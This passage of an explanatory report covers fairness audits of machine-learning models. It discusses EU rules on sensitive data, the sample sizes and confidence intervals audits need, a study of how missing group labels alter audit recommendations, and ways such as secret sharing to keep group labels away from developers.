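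Unlike the US exception for self-tests, Article 4a covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, so it could allow a developer to build an oracle subset. But building one becomes harder to justify as label-free methods improve. If a label-free subset corrects a bias as well as a group-balanced one, the developer can hardly show that the correction required data on ethnicity. The developer would still need such data to measure the result by ethnic group.

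Under the deletion rule, a developer that must delete its group labels after correcting one version of a model may have to collect them again to check the next version.

### Labels for training and labels for checking

Group balancing requires a group label for every example that might go into the balanced subset, before training starts. For an audit, developers need labels only for a sample of the people the model serves, and they can collect these after training. They can therefore realistically train without group labels and then collect a few hundred for an audit.

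A model trained without group labels still needs that audit, because it can have good overall accuracy and fail on a small group, as happened on Waterbirds. Pseudo-groups inferred from a model's errors can't replace the audit, since they miss the same groups that error-based training misses.

An audit requires the right answer for each person as well as group labels. A bank, for example, learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have.

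### How many people an audit needs

Suppose that an audit includes 25 people from a group and the model is right for 20 of them. Measured accuracy is *p* = 0.8, with *n* = 25. Wilson's formula, which is more reliable for small samples than the usual textbook one, gives a 95% confidence interval of

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

Here this comes to (0.877 ± 0.175) ÷ 1.154, or 60.9% to 91.1%, so the audit can't distinguish a model that serves the group well from one that fails more than a third of its members.

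The incomplete-data study mentioned above excludes groups with fewer than 25 people from its audits, and the groups it retains have a median size of 161. The table shows the interval for these sizes and two larger ones. The last column assumes that the auditors don't know who belongs to the group and have to sample the whole population at random.

| People from the group | Correct predictions | 95% interval for accuracy | Total sample if the group is 2% of the population |
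|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 60.9–91.1% | 1,250 |
| 161 | 129 | 73.3–85.6% | 8,050 |
| 400 | 320 | 75.8–83.6% | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77.4–82.4% | 50,000 |

To plan an audit, it is more useful to start from the gap that it should be able to detect. If the comparison group is so large that its accuracy has almost no sampling error, the number of people needed from the smaller group is roughly

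*n* = 7.85 × *a*(1 − *a*) ÷ gap²

where *a* is the smaller group's accuracy. This gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. If the model is right for 90% of the larger group, detecting an accuracy of 80% in the smaller one takes about 126 people, 85% takes about 400, and 88% takes about 2,070.

Checking equalised odds requires more people, because the criterion compares error rates among those with the same true outcome. If one in ten members of a group has a disease, an audit that needs 126 sick members must include about 1,260 people from that group.

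Measured worst-group accuracy is also usually too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. If a model is exactly 80% accurate on each of 12 groups, and each group is tested with 161 people, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 75% on average by chance alone. An auditor who reports only that figure would suggest a disparity that doesn't exist.

An audit may leave out very small groups, and the worst-served group could be one of them. The study of incomplete data divided people into 18 combinations of race and sex, but on average only 12 had at least 25 people in the test data.

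### What happens to an audit when labels are missing

The same study tested how missing labels affect which method an audit recommends. It used American Community Survey data for four tasks, such as predicting income or employment. The audit chose among standard training, reweighting, two ways of blending training examples, and setting separate decision thresholds for each group. It compared them by worst-group accuracy or one of three other fairness criteria.

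The study hid protected labels in ten ways. Seven scenarios left 80%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 20%, 10% or 0% of the labels visible, chosen at random. In the other three, the study kept labels for one majority group four times as often as for everyone else. It repeated each audit on 28 divisions of the data with five random seeds.

Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of cases. But even when the audit had every label, rerunning it with a different seed changed the recommendation in 53.8% of cases, and in 66.1% for audits that chose by worst-group accuracy. An organisation that compared its recommendations only before and after losing labels might therefore blame the missing data for ordinary variation between runs.

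The comparison isn't quite fair, because a new seed also changed which people were in the data, while hiding labels did not. The study acknowledges that this inflates the baseline. The comparison therefore shows that the recommendations were unstable even with full information, but not that missing labels are harmless.

With no labels at all, the recommendation changed in 43.7% of cases, counting methods with identical predictions as one. The raw figure was 60.2%, but some of those changes were only in the method's name. Without groups to work with, reweighting and one of the blending methods produced exactly the same predictions as standard training, and the audit broke such ties alphabetically.

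The study withheld group labels only from the methods, and always used the true groups to measure fairness and choose among them. Its results support training with incomplete labels when a fully labelled test set is available, but they don't show that an auditor can check fairness without one.

Even with true labels, it was hard to say which group was worst off. Two runs of standard training with different seeds disagreed 58.4% of the time, so an organisation that collected more data for the group that came last in one audit might well have chosen a different group after a rerun.

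The study recommends that every audit report nine things, which fall under three questions:

- **What did the audit compare?** The report should list all candidate methods, the rule for choosing among them, and any methods whose predictions were identical.
- **How reliable is the comparison?** It should state how often a rerun with full labels changes the result, how many labels were available, and whether some groups lost more labels than others.
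- **Who bears the cost?** It should give the gaps for combinations of attributes, worst-group accuracy beside overall accuracy, and the identity of the worst-off group, including how often it changes.

New York City law already requires some of this. Audits of automated hiring tools there must report results by sex, race and their combinations, and count the people whose category is unknown. Auditors may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. The nine items don't explicitly include each group's size or a confidence interval, and without these a reader can't tell a serious disparity from the kind of chance variation calculated above.

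### Keeping the labels away from developers

An organisation can use group labels without showing them to the people who build its models. The simplest arrangement is a separate internal team. Developers send it the model's predictions with a code for each person, and the team matches them to the labels and returns only the model's accuracy for each group. This fits Article 4a fairly well, since the data stay within the organisation and only authorised staff see them. The arrangement requires a second team and secure storage, and matching records introduces some errors. People outside the organisation also have to trust the results it reports.

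An outside auditor can check fairness more independently, but it faces legal obstacles. Article 4a bars other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data, so a European company that has collected labels under that article can't simply give them to an auditor. An auditor that collects its own labels would need its own legal basis. US lenders have more freedom because they can share self-test results with an independent auditor without losing the privilege.

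Encryption can reduce the need to trust any single holder. One method, called secret sharing, splits each label into two numbers that are meaningless on their own. Suppose that a label is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else:

1. For each person, choose a random number from 0 to 999,999 and give it to the first holder.
2. Give the second holder the label minus that number, adding a million if the result is negative.
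3. Tell both holders which people the model got wrong, and have each add up its numbers for those people.
4. Add the two totals and keep the remainder after dividing by a million.

The random numbers cancel out, leaving the number of errors in group B. Adding up everyone's numbers in the same way gives the size of the group, and the two totals give its accuracy. Neither holder alone can identify a member of group B, but they could if they pooled their numbers. Article 4a doesn't specify whether holding one of the two numbers counts as access to sensitive data.

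This works well for audits because they need only totals. Data selection is harder to keep private because the selected subset can reveal the labels. If a dataset has 9,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, a balanced subset keeps everyone in B and 1,000 people from A. Developers who see the subset can infer that all 8,000 discarded people belong to A. Group reweighting reveals even more, since each person's weight identifies their group. To prevent this, the label holder would have to train the model, or the parties would have to train it on encrypted data, which requires far more computation than adding up errors.

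Repeated audits can also leak information. If developers request results for 100 people and then for 99 of them, the group that shrinks by one is the missing person's group. To prevent this, the label holder can limit the number of requests, refuse to report on small groups or add random noise to the totals. Noise with a standard deviation of three people would typically shift the measured accuracy of a group of 400 by less than one percentage point, and that of a group of 25 by about 12 points.
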